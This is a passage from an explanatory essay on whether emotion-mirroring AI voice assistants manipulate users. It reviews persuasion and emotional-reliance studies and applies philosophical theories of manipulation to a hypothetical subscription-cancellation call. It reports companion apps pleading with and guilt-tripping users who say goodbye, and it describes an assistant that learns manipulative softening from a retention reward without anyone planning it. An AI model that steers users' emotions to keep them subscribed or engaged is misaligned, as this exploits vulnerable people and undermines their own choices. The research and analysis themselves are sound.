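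The percentage is large because the starting rate is small. A rate of 2.9% is about one choice in 34. If one more person had picked the promoted product after hearing the neutral voice, the starting rate would have been about 5.9%, and the same final rate would have been an increase of roughly 950%. In the question-answering task, the authoritative voice raised the selection of a false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%. That change is nearly as large in percentage points, but the relative increase is only 240.5%.

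Changes of more than 50 points are hard to attribute to chance, even with 36 people, but their exact size is uncertain. Each style had its own neutral-voice baseline, and in the question-answering task participants chose the promoted answer 22.7%, 27.2% or 34.8% of the time in these baselines. Differences in the material, or chance, could therefore shift the rate by about 12 points without any change of voice. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and their average age was 22.6. The participants also made their choices in a mock shop, where a bad purchase matters less than it does at home.

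Zhang and colleagues tested voices that kept the same style for every listener, so they did not test mirroring, but their results are still relevant to what a softened voice might do. The results are less alarming for warmth than for authority. On a seven-point scale, an emotional voice at normal strength raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but an exaggerated version barely raised it. When the voice was used to persuade people of a false statement, a friendly tone lowered their trust from 4.91 to 4.42 and an urgent tone lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant found the friendly voice too casual for the subject, and some listeners evidently hear warmth as a sales technique and discount it.

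Recognising the style did not reliably protect participants from the voices' influence. At the end of the main experiment, they named the style correctly about three-quarters of the time, but the voices had still influenced them. Intensity was much harder to hear, and listeners in the preliminary study told normal from exaggerated versions with 55.7% accuracy, little better than guessing.

### Voices like the listener's

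An assistant could also match the sound of the user's voice, regardless of the user's mood. In June 2026, the University of Cincinnati's *UC research* described a study led by the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness. Her team analysed more than 7,000 investment pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme where entrepreneurs seek funding, and measured how closely each entrepreneur's timbre resembled that of the investors who backed them. They also studied more than 2,000 campaigns on the fundraising site Kickstarter and ran four experiments with advertisements. Similar or familiar-sounding voices were more persuasive in all of these.

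Hyun's doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), appears to contain an earlier version of this work. Across 2,791 Kickstarter campaigns, speakers whose voices were closer to a statistical average raised more money. The advantage was smaller when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed the campaign, which suggests that listeners rely on the voice most when they have little else to judge by. In five laboratory studies, listeners trusted a recommender more when it sounded like them and were more likely to accept its recommendation, whether the voice was human or AI-generated.

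The fundraising data alone could mislead, because people with average-sounding voices may also have familiar accents or better microphones, or may sell products with wider appeal. The laboratory studies are stronger evidence because they followed the effect from similarity through trust to a choice. If their findings hold up, they raise a problem separate from emotional mirroring. A company could copy a caller's timbre from a few seconds of speech, or it could analyse nobody and pick a voice close to the average for its customers, and neither would require knowing how the caller feels.

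Similarity of personality seems to matter less. Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, cloned the voices of four students, a very extraverted man and woman and a very introverted man and woman. Each of 146 students heard two of these voices read a five-minute passage about job burnout. Extraverted listeners did not like the extraverted voices any more than introverted listeners did. Both groups tended to prefer the extraverted woman to the introverted one and liked the two men about equally.

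Hackney and colleagues used only one voice for each type, so they could not separate the effect of extraversion from that of other differences between the four speakers. A recorded lecture on burnout also gives rapport little chance to develop. Still, their experiment, which used voices cloned from real people, did not reproduce Nass and Lee's earlier finding that people prefer a voice with a personality like their own. Nass and Lee had used artificial voices built to sound introverted or extraverted.

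### Persuasion in live conversation

In the mock shop, people heard a voice deliver a set message, whereas a live conversation gives them arguments to weigh and a chance to answer back. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports on a study in the journal *PNAS* by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues. In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited about 4,300 US adults and had AI callers try to change their minds by phone. Half the participants discussed defence spending and the other half aid to the poor. The caller's voice was randomly assigned to sound male or female.

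The apparent gender of the voice made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their views. The topic and the listener mattered more. People moved further on defence than on aid to the poor, and women were more open to changing their minds than men. However, *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, reports that female-sounding voices lost some persuasiveness when they took a position that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices did not, even though all the callers worked from the same prompt.

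Busby and colleagues' result shows that an obvious feature of a voice can have almost no overall effect when the voice is used to persuade someone who can reply. They did not vary mirroring, so the result can't show that mirroring is harmless. Their sample was about 120 times the size of Zhang and colleagues'. The two results may differ because the studies tested different features, since an authoritative manner is not the same as a male voice, or because the settings were different. An experiment that used Zhang and colleagues' voices in live calls would help to decide between these explanations.

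Other work suggests that conversations persuade mostly through their content. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Their advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

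A voice assistant always faces a similar limit, because people can't listen as fast as they can read. It may therefore be less persuasive than a chatbot, and its manner may account for more of its influence. No experiment described here tests these guesses.

### Humanlike voices and perceived risk

A voice might also affect choices by making people less wary. The business professor Andrew Chen and his colleagues surveyed 277 voice assistant users, according to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026). Those who saw more human qualities in their assistant tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. The link between human qualities and perceived risk was mainly indirect, through enjoyment.

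The headline is stronger than a survey can justify. Chen's team used structural equation modelling, a method that checks whether a set of correlations fits an assumed chain of causes. The same correlations could arise if the causes ran the other way, and people who worry little about security relaxed and enjoyed the device more. The team did not test the effect of altering an assistant's voice. Still, the survey gives researchers a reason to test whether a caller who feels at ease with a mirroring assistant reads out her card number more readily, even if her opinion of the company stays the same.

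### Emotional matching on its own

None of the 2025 or 2026 experiments described so far varies only the assistant's response to the user's emotion. *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (Jeong, Na and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Thirty students in South Korea talked to a humanlike character in virtual reality. They spoke 12 scripted sentences, most neutral in wording, and acted each one in a happy, sad or angry tone. In one version, software classified the emotion in the student's voice and added a label such as "angry" to the transcript before a language model wrote the reply. In the other, the model received only the transcript. Every student tried both versions, and the character's voice and appearance stayed the same.

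Students reported more rapport with the version that received the labels. They found it more humanlike and its dialogue better, and 28 of the 30 said they would rather use it in future. However, the text-only version scored higher for attractiveness and interest, and the two scored about the same for synchrony, the sense of being in time with each other. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a fitting emotional response matters more than mechanical mimicry.

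In this experiment the character mostly sympathised with the students and did not take on their tone. It used the same voice throughout, but the emotion labels led it to add sympathetic phrases and exclamations that the text-only version often left out. Students may simply have preferred a character that expressed some feeling to one that expressed none. This is more plausible because they strongly preferred the version that used the labels even though the software recognised only 19% of the angry sentences, compared with 95% of the sad ones and 92% of the happy ones. Giving the character random labels would have shown how much of the benefit depended on identifying the emotion correctly.

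The students were also acting, and a person pretending to be sad doesn't need comfort. Jeong and colleagues did not measure trust, and the students made no decisions that the character could have influenced.

Developers of emotional assistants often measure how well replies fit the user's emotion, which is an even less direct measure of trust. In the human evaluation for *Sympatheia* (2026), which presents an emotionally adaptive voice assistant, 20 people recruited online listened to a spoken question and read what the speaker was supposed to be feeling. They then heard seven systems' replies and rated from 1 to 5 how well each fitted that emotion. The 840 ratings can be used to rank the systems by how appropriate they sound to an onlooker, but an onlooker who finds a reply fitting may not trust it, and the upset person it addresses might find it intrusive.

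A direct test would recruit callers who are genuinely upset and have an assistant say the same words to all of them. Its tone would follow the caller's own for some, stay even for others, or follow a recording of a different caller, as in Bailenson and Yee's replay. The experimenters would count how many callers accepted an offer, and later ask those who accepted whether they were glad they had.

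### How large an effect would matter

The assistant in the cancellation call lowers its pitch, slows down and responds to signs of distress. The evidence differs for each kind of matching. Experiments on matching a user's style of speech, including its pitch, loudness and speed, show no dependable gain in trust, and some users preferred a voice that did the opposite. The evidence is better for similar timbre, which raised both trust and acceptance of recommendations in the laboratory, but the cancellation assistant does not copy timbre. Users like an assistant more and feel more rapport with it when it responds to their emotions, but it is still unknown whether an emotionally matched tone changes what they decide.

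Small experiments are also poor at ruling out effects that would matter to a company. In the earlier example, 55% of tired callers stay after an ordinary reply and 58% after a softened one. An experimenter would need about 4,300 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Gálvez and colleagues had 98 players in total, and Jeong and colleagues had 30 students. The difference is too small for either team to find, but it would keep 3,000 extra subscribers for every 100,000 tired callers, and a large streaming service could measure it on its ordinary calls.

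## Effects of emotional voices over weeks of use

The woman in the cancellation call speaks to the assistant once, but someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening hears its voice hundreds of times a year, so effects too small to notice in one call could add up. The main worry is emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to an AI system or dependence on it for emotional support.

OpenAI raised this worry in its August 2024 *GPT-4o System Card*, which covered the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* quotes OpenAI as saying that some early testers used language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". One had told it, "This is our last day together." According to AllSides (2024), OpenAI added that an assistant that completes tasks and remembers details about its user is compelling but could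 encourage dependence. A tester's goodbye is weak evidence of attachment, since people say such things half in jest, but it gave researchers a reason to look for stronger evidence.

### How rapport could become reliance

Suppose a man whose wife has recently died talks to a voice assistant one evening. Its voice slows down with his, he feels heard, and he sleeps better. The next time he feels low, he opens the app sooner, because it helped before and, unlike his sister, it is always available and never needs his support. After two months he rings his sister less often. She gets used to this and rings less too, which gives him more reason to talk to the assistant. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research that found a similar loop among users of AI companions, apps that offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. Loneliness led people to the apps, and continued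 use could then isolate them further from the people they knew.

Lonely people have more empty evenings and may use a talking assistant more for that reason, without the assistant making them any lonelier. A survey that finds heavy users lonelier than light users therefore doesn't show whether use causes loneliness or loneliness causes use. Following the same people for months helps only partly, since a bereavement can increase both loneliness and use within weeks.

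Random assignment is the best way to separate the effects of an emotional voice from those of loneliness. If researchers choose at random who gets an emotional voice, lonely people should be spread evenly across the groups, and a clear difference at the end probably comes from the voice. To learn whether using an assistant does harm at all, researchers would also need a group that does not use one.

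### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of voice and text run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

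A third of the participants used text only. Another third used Advanced Voice Mode instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, and the rest used the same voice mode instructed to be more engaging than usual. Within each group, some participants got a personal topic every day, such as their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as budgeting, and some could talk about anything. That made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive or unhealthy patterns).

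Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. But participants who chose to spend more time using the chatbot had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

Participants had to use the chatbot for at least 140 minutes over the four weeks. Most stayed close to that minimum, but a few went far beyond it. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time and found that the heaviest users socialised significantly less by the end and reported significantly more dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation. There was also some self-selection, as people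 who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

In March 2025, Phang and colleagues gave a more favourable account of voice. When they held usage time constant, both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text was, although long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use. The trial's current abstract reports no such advantage, and there is good reason to distrust an analysis that holds time constant, because a voice may affect people partly by changing how long they talk. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice harmed people by making them talk longer, comparing only people who talked for equally long would leave out that harm.

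The trial's null result is only partly reassuring. More than 60% of recruits did not finish, and five minutes a day for four weeks is little exposure compared with the habits that cause concern. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any immediate jump. Participants could not choose their voice, and people may grow attached more readily to one they have picked. On average, participants finished the month less lonely but socialising less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The engaging voice also differed from the neutral one in its whole personality, so the trial did not test mirroring by itself.

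### Emotional conversations in ordinary use

Phang and colleagues studied ordinary use by having software search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. No person read the conversations. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

However, the trial suggests that voice itself does not make people more emotional. When participants were randomly assigned to use voice, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice conversations contained more emotional cues. The assistant produced such cues more often in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Consistent with this, conversations in the older Standard Voice Mode contained slightly more emotional cues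 than those in Advanced Voice Mode, even though the older mode worked from transcripts. The researchers suggest that the novelty of Advanced Voice Mode may also explain this difference.

Emotional use was very unevenly spread. Among about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most showed any given emotional cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a small number showed it in more than half. Over the following weeks, the cues declined or held steady for most users and increased for a minority. Averages can easily hide harm that affects only a few users. If an engaging voice made one user in fifty seriously dependent, a trial group of 109 would contain about two such people.

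One of the cues was mirroring by the assistant. Because the software worked from transcripts, it could detect when the assistant repeated a user's words but not when the assistant lowered its voice to match the user's.

In the researchers' survey, which also drew 4,076 replies, only a minority of users thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than others at changes in the model, such as a new voice or personality. People who still use ChatGPT's older voices will face such a change when those voices are withdrawn.

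### Going without

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) provided a missing comparison with people who stopped using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness remained.

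Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of conversation topics involved relationships or personal reflection. An assistant can therefore displace human company even when people don't confide in it. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to AI. Participants knew whether they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers, although the one-day group was meant to reduce that problem. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account longer, but not for those who used AI for more minutes a day. This counts somewhat against the idea that daily minutes are the best measure of risk.

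The experiment removed assistants entirely, so it can't show what an emotional voice adds to the effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who used AI more socially, through the companion app Character.AI. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later, through less interaction with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. They also chose to use the app themselves, so it is again unclear whether the companionship or the lower well-being came first.

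### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The last comparison suggests that the benefit comes from the companion's manner as well as from having something to talk to. The relief seemed to depend on feeling heard, which is what the comfort version of the cancellation assistant is meant to provide.

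Other people may still relieve loneliness better than AI companions do. In one experiment covered by the same review, texting a randomly assigned student or other peer daily reduced loneliness more than texting a companion did, though participants had briefly met their human partners beforehand. In another study, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without the app. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* adds that structured mental health programmes using conversational AI have reduced anxiety, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support.

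These benefits don't rule out the loop described earlier, because a person can feel less lonely after every conversation and still see fewer people by the end of the year. Whether that happens probably depends on what the assistant replaces. The widower loses something if he stops ringing his sister, but someone who is housebound and has no one to ring late at night may lose very little. Requiring every assistant to sound flat would take the relief away from both.

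### What OpenAI measured for GPT-Live

OpenAI's published tests for emotional reliance examine the model's replies rather than its users. OpenAI introduced them in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) after working with more than 170 mental health experts. A language model grades each reply, and the score is the share that does not break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT, so a score of 0.90 means one reply in ten failed. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company wants the model to detect when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with real people and professional help.

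In July 2026, OpenAI ran two versions of the test on its full-duplex GPT-Live models. One used prompts that OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to synthetic speech, and the other used prompts drawn from recordings that users had agreed to share.

| Emotional reliance score | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
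| Prompts from real use | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

GPT-Live-1's failures fell from 28% to 9% on the synthetic prompts. On the prompts from real use, they rose from 12% to 18%, but OpenAI says this difference was not statistically significant. The card does not give the number of prompts. With 200 prompts for each model, treated as separate samples, a six-point gap could well be chance, but with 400 it would be significant.

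OpenAI chose both sets to be hard, so the scores do not show how often the model fails in everyday conversation. It built the real-use test around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal responses. This should, if anything, favour the newer model, because the test targets the older one's weak spots, so the lack of improvement is more worrying than the small drop alone would suggest. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous than invented ones, and that success on synthetic prompts may not carry over. It also says that failures in the real-use set can be subtler and less severe.

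The test may also miss the effects of the voice itself. For the prompts from real use, OpenAI describes transcribing the recordings before generating the replies, so the model may have received the users' words without their tone. The card does not mention grading the tone of the replies either. A reply could pass by telling a user to call a friend, even if the voice was so tender that the user would rather keep talking to the assistant. To find out whether that happens, OpenAI would have to follow users over time. At the launch, Thurrott reported, it promised "longer-term measurement and post-launch monitoring" of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, and the July scores may not hold for that newer model.

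### Staying after goodbye

A company that earns more when people stay has a reason to discourage them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in short text chats and say goodbye after four exchanges, and they collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving.

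Across five of the six apps studied, an average of 37.4% of replies to a user's goodbye used emotional manipulation. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59%, followed by Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, at 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, had no such replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. Flourish was also the only app that sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, though a single app can't establish it.

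These tactics go well beyond mirroring a user's tone. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others pleaded, and a few described grabbing the user by the arm.

In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 adults chatted by text with a bot named Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell, and longer after each of the five tactics. They stayed for 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

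Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt played no detectable part. Anger led people to write more in response to the tactics, often to object, but did not explain the extra time. Many people were polite, and one answered a pleading message by telling the bot it had "been more than enough". In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving.

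In a further experiment, the "one more thing" message was equally effective after chats of 5 and 15 minutes. So the tactic works without a long relationship, and its success is not evidence of dependence. The delays were short, and the participants were paid volunteers who knew they could go on chatting. It is still unknown whether such messages work better or worse on someone who has used an app for a year.

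In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral farewell scored 46, the pleading message 70 and the message with the grabbed arm 74. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people longest, scored 43. A company may lose users over a clumsy plea, but these results give it little commercial reason to give up the subtler message.

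## When mirroring becomes manipulation

The "one more thing" message kept people talking without annoying them, and a softened voice on a cancellation call might do the same. Annoyance is therefore a poor guide to manipulation, and philosophers have looked for a better one. They mostly agree about swindlers but disagree about cases like the cancellation call, in which the caller hears nothing false and is still free to cancel.

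### Bypassing reason

People often think at first that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message people don't notice makes them buy a drink.

Taken literally, this test would class none of the four versions as manipulative, because the woman can still think about the half-price offer and turn it down, however soft the voice. But guilt trips and nagging would pass too, since they work on people who are thinking clearly. A looser test counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. That would cover the sales and learned versions, where the warmth of a voice affects a decision about money. It would also cover dressing up for a job interview, because a good suit can influence the interviewer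 even though it is weak evidence of what someone is like at work.

Moti Gorin, another philosopher, argues that manipulation need not bypass or subvert reason. A con man with forged papers, for instance, may rely on his victim to reason correctly from them. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In the sales version, the voice softens for every tired caller, whether or not staying would be good for her, so the softening does not track her reasons. The slower speech in the clarity version does track them, because it helps her understand the facts about her account.

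According to the encyclopedia entry, definitions like Gorin's face a difficulty because "reasons" can mean several things. The woman's own reason for leaving is that the company charged her twice. If she watches something every night, she may also have a good reason to take the discount, whatever she feels at half past nine. An assistant could follow one of these reasons and ignore the other.

### Hidden influence

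*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account of manipulation in writing about technology. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decision-making covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting them. People can't allow for an influence they don't know about, so they may carry out someone else's plan while thinking the decision was their own.

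The three philosophers accept that manipulation can do a person good. Suppose you plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't, and your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them. You stay sober, but they have still manipulated you, because they hid what they were doing. On this view, friends who openly parade martinis in front of you have not manipulated you, because you know they are tempting you and can decide how to respond.

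Hardly anyone knows exactly why a voice affects them, so the account needs to limit how much of an influence must be in the open. Its defenders say that people can rely on reliable assumptions about what others are trying to do. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess, without knowing any psychology, that health officials want to put her off smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly arranged the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would count as hidden.

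When a helpline's voice assistant slows down for a tired caller, she will probably assume that the company wants her to understand what it tells her, or that helplines are designed to sound kind. She is roughly right if the company's aim is clarity or comfort, but wrong if it chose the gentle voice for sales, after finding that callers cancel less when the assistant mirrors their emotions. In that case, the company is exploiting her tiredness to keep her from cancelling.

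*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. The sales version might not meet that definition, because the caller surely knows that a streaming service would like to keep her. It does meet the wider definition, because she doesn't know that the voice is part of the attempt. Zhang and colleagues call tone, pitch and rhythm a covert channel for this reason, and add that people take a voice for ordinary social contact.

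The comfort version is harder to classify. Its mirroring is just as hidden, but it changes only her mood, and her cancellation goes through. This is not manipulation if manipulation has to affect a decision, but it is if changing someone's emotions is enough. In that case, the designers' kindness is no more of a defence than the friends' good intentions were.

### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulators, such as a swindler who poses as a police officer, Iago in *Othello*, and an adult who sulks until a friend gives in, all try to move another person away from an ideal. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers", each with its proper setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and direct attention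 to what matters. Noggle lists "certain tones of voice" among the ways to create a false impression without asserting anything.

Mirroring works mainly on emotion. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully. The threat to her job is real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. A voice's kindness is similarly irrelevant to whether a streaming service is worth $15 a month, but the designers of the sales version may be counting on it to influence the caller's decision. Soothing the caller could also harm her by weakening her annoyance about the second charge, because that annoyance keeps a relevant fact in her mind.

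Noggle judges the influence by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person. Designers who sincerely believe that nobody should lie awake over a $15 mistake are trying to move the caller towards an emotion that fits the situation, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". He compares it to describing starving children vividly so that a listener feels properly sad about them. By this standard, the comfort version is not manipulative, even if it works through tone alone. The same voice would be manipulative if the designers privately thought that she had every right to be angry and calmed her down anyway.

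Noggle accepts that, under this rule, an advertiser who believes his own emotional advertising does not manipulate anyone, though he may be doing something else wrong. A sales team convinced that subscribers are happier with half-price television would not be manipulating anyone either. The designers in the sales version are harder to judge, because they had cancellation figures and may never have formed a view of what the caller ought to feel. If they never asked whether they were leading callers astray, they did not obviously intend to.

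Other versions of the theory put less weight on the influencer's mind. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks whether the influence makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes, and he restates this theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). A plausible example of such a mistake is giving weight to a voice's warmth when deciding about a subscription. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards Noggle's theory as the most significant of those that define manipulation from the influencer's side, so it is still disputed whose viewpoint counts.

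### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation in terms of indifference. An influencer acts manipulatively, on this account, if he uses a method to make someone do, think or feel something and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. He may still care that she has such reasons. For example, a parent can know that a child has good reason to go to bed and still use whatever gets the child upstairs. Klenk counts this as manipulative, but he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that such behaviour is often permissible.

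He reaches this view by arguing that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example he takes from Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. In one of Gorin's examples, an office worker openly tempts a rival who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, in order to beat her to a promotion.

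Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a salesperson manipulates a car buyer by appealing to her pride depends, oddly, on how alert she is. If she sees through the appeal, he has not manipulated her. A customer who missed the trick would seem partly at fault, and governments might settle for educating the public when they ought to restrain the sellers.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can answer part of this. They also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, so a sales script can be one even if a particular customer sees through it. Their answer to cases of open influence is weaker. They say a guilt trip is coercion if the daughter can't resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if she can. But nobody forced her, and calling it persuasion leaves out why her father chose to work on her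 guilt. The companion apps that pleaded with departing users also hid nothing, yet De Freitas and colleagues classed the pleas as manipulative. Secrecy probably makes manipulation more effective without being essential to it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a similar position, accepting covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

Klenk turns his definition into a hypothetical question for designers. For example, would the makers of the meditation app Headspace still have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications if these had not shown users reasons to be mindful? By his definition, a yes counts against the makers, although the paper prints "no" here, apparently by mistake.

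The clarity version passes because its designers slowed the voice to help callers understand the explanation. The sales version fails because its designers would have chosen the soft voice even though, unlike the discount, it gives the caller no reason to stay. More surprisingly, the comfort version also seems to fail. Its designers want the caller to feel better, and they would use the same tone whether or not it helped her see a reason to, such as her problem now being solved. Klenk could reply that this manipulation is harmless. He concedes that a great many ordinary sales would also count as manipulative, but then calling something manipulative is no longer enough to show that it is wrong.

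### The verdicts compared

The table applies each test to the call as described, with no announcement that the voice adapts.

| Test | Clarity | Comfort | Sales | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Deliberately fails to track reasons | No | Unclear, as no decision is at stake | Yes | Only if the failure counts as deliberate |
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | Only if changing a mood is enough | Yes | No, unless someone meant to hide it |
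| Intention to lead astray | No | No, if the designers think calm suits her | Only if the designers think the warmth misleads her | No |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | No | Yes, though perhaps harmless | Yes | Yes, if the company counts as the influencer |

The clarity version passes every test, although it sounds the same as the sales version until the offer. An auditor with only recordings of the softened voice could not tell the two apart. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the company's trials, success measures and rejected alternatives, none of which a caller can see. A ban on all mirroring would remove the clarity version along with the others.

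Suppose the sales assistant began by explaining that it adjusts its voice to the caller's because callers then tend to stay, and the woman understood this. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, this would no longer be manipulation because the influence would not be hidden. Klenk would still consider it manipulation because the company would be just as indifferent to her reasons. Noggle also allows for open manipulation, noting that people can know someone is playing on their emotions and still give in. The explanation would be worthwhile because it would give her a better chance to resist, but the company would still be using the voice to get her to stay.

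Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. The encyclopedia entry cites a case by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a patient takes a drug mainly because refusing would upset the doctor. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. The sales assistant applies little pressure like this, because it makes one offer and cancels at the second request. If its voice sounded hurt when she said no, it would apply much more, and she would certainly notice.

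### When nobody intended the effect

In the learned version, training on user retention produced the softened voice without anyone planning it. If manipulation requires someone to intend it, this may not be manipulation.

Noggle defends the requirement of intent by comparing manipulation to lying. Someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken but not lying. He adds that forbidding manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are doing it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden. Their reason is that people expect accidents and nature to shape their moods but do not expect others to meddle with them.

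These arguments suit individuals better than companies. A person may have no way to check an unconscious habit, but an engineer can test how the assistant answers tired and lively voices, and look up which callers stayed. A company can therefore find out what its system is doing, so a rule requiring it to check would make sense. The softening also resulted from the company's own process, which kept whatever raised retention.

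*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. It examines four features that a definition of manipulation might use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and describes the problems with each, but doesn't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. To find incentives, Carroll and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of causes. In the learned version, the assistant's tone affects the caller's mood, her mood affects her decision, and her decision sets the reward. Because a path from tone to reward runs through her mood, the system has an incentive to change it. If the company rewarded the assistant for getting fewer requests to repeat something, the main path would run through her understanding instead.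 The company could have drawn this diagram before training and foreseen the risk of the target it chose.

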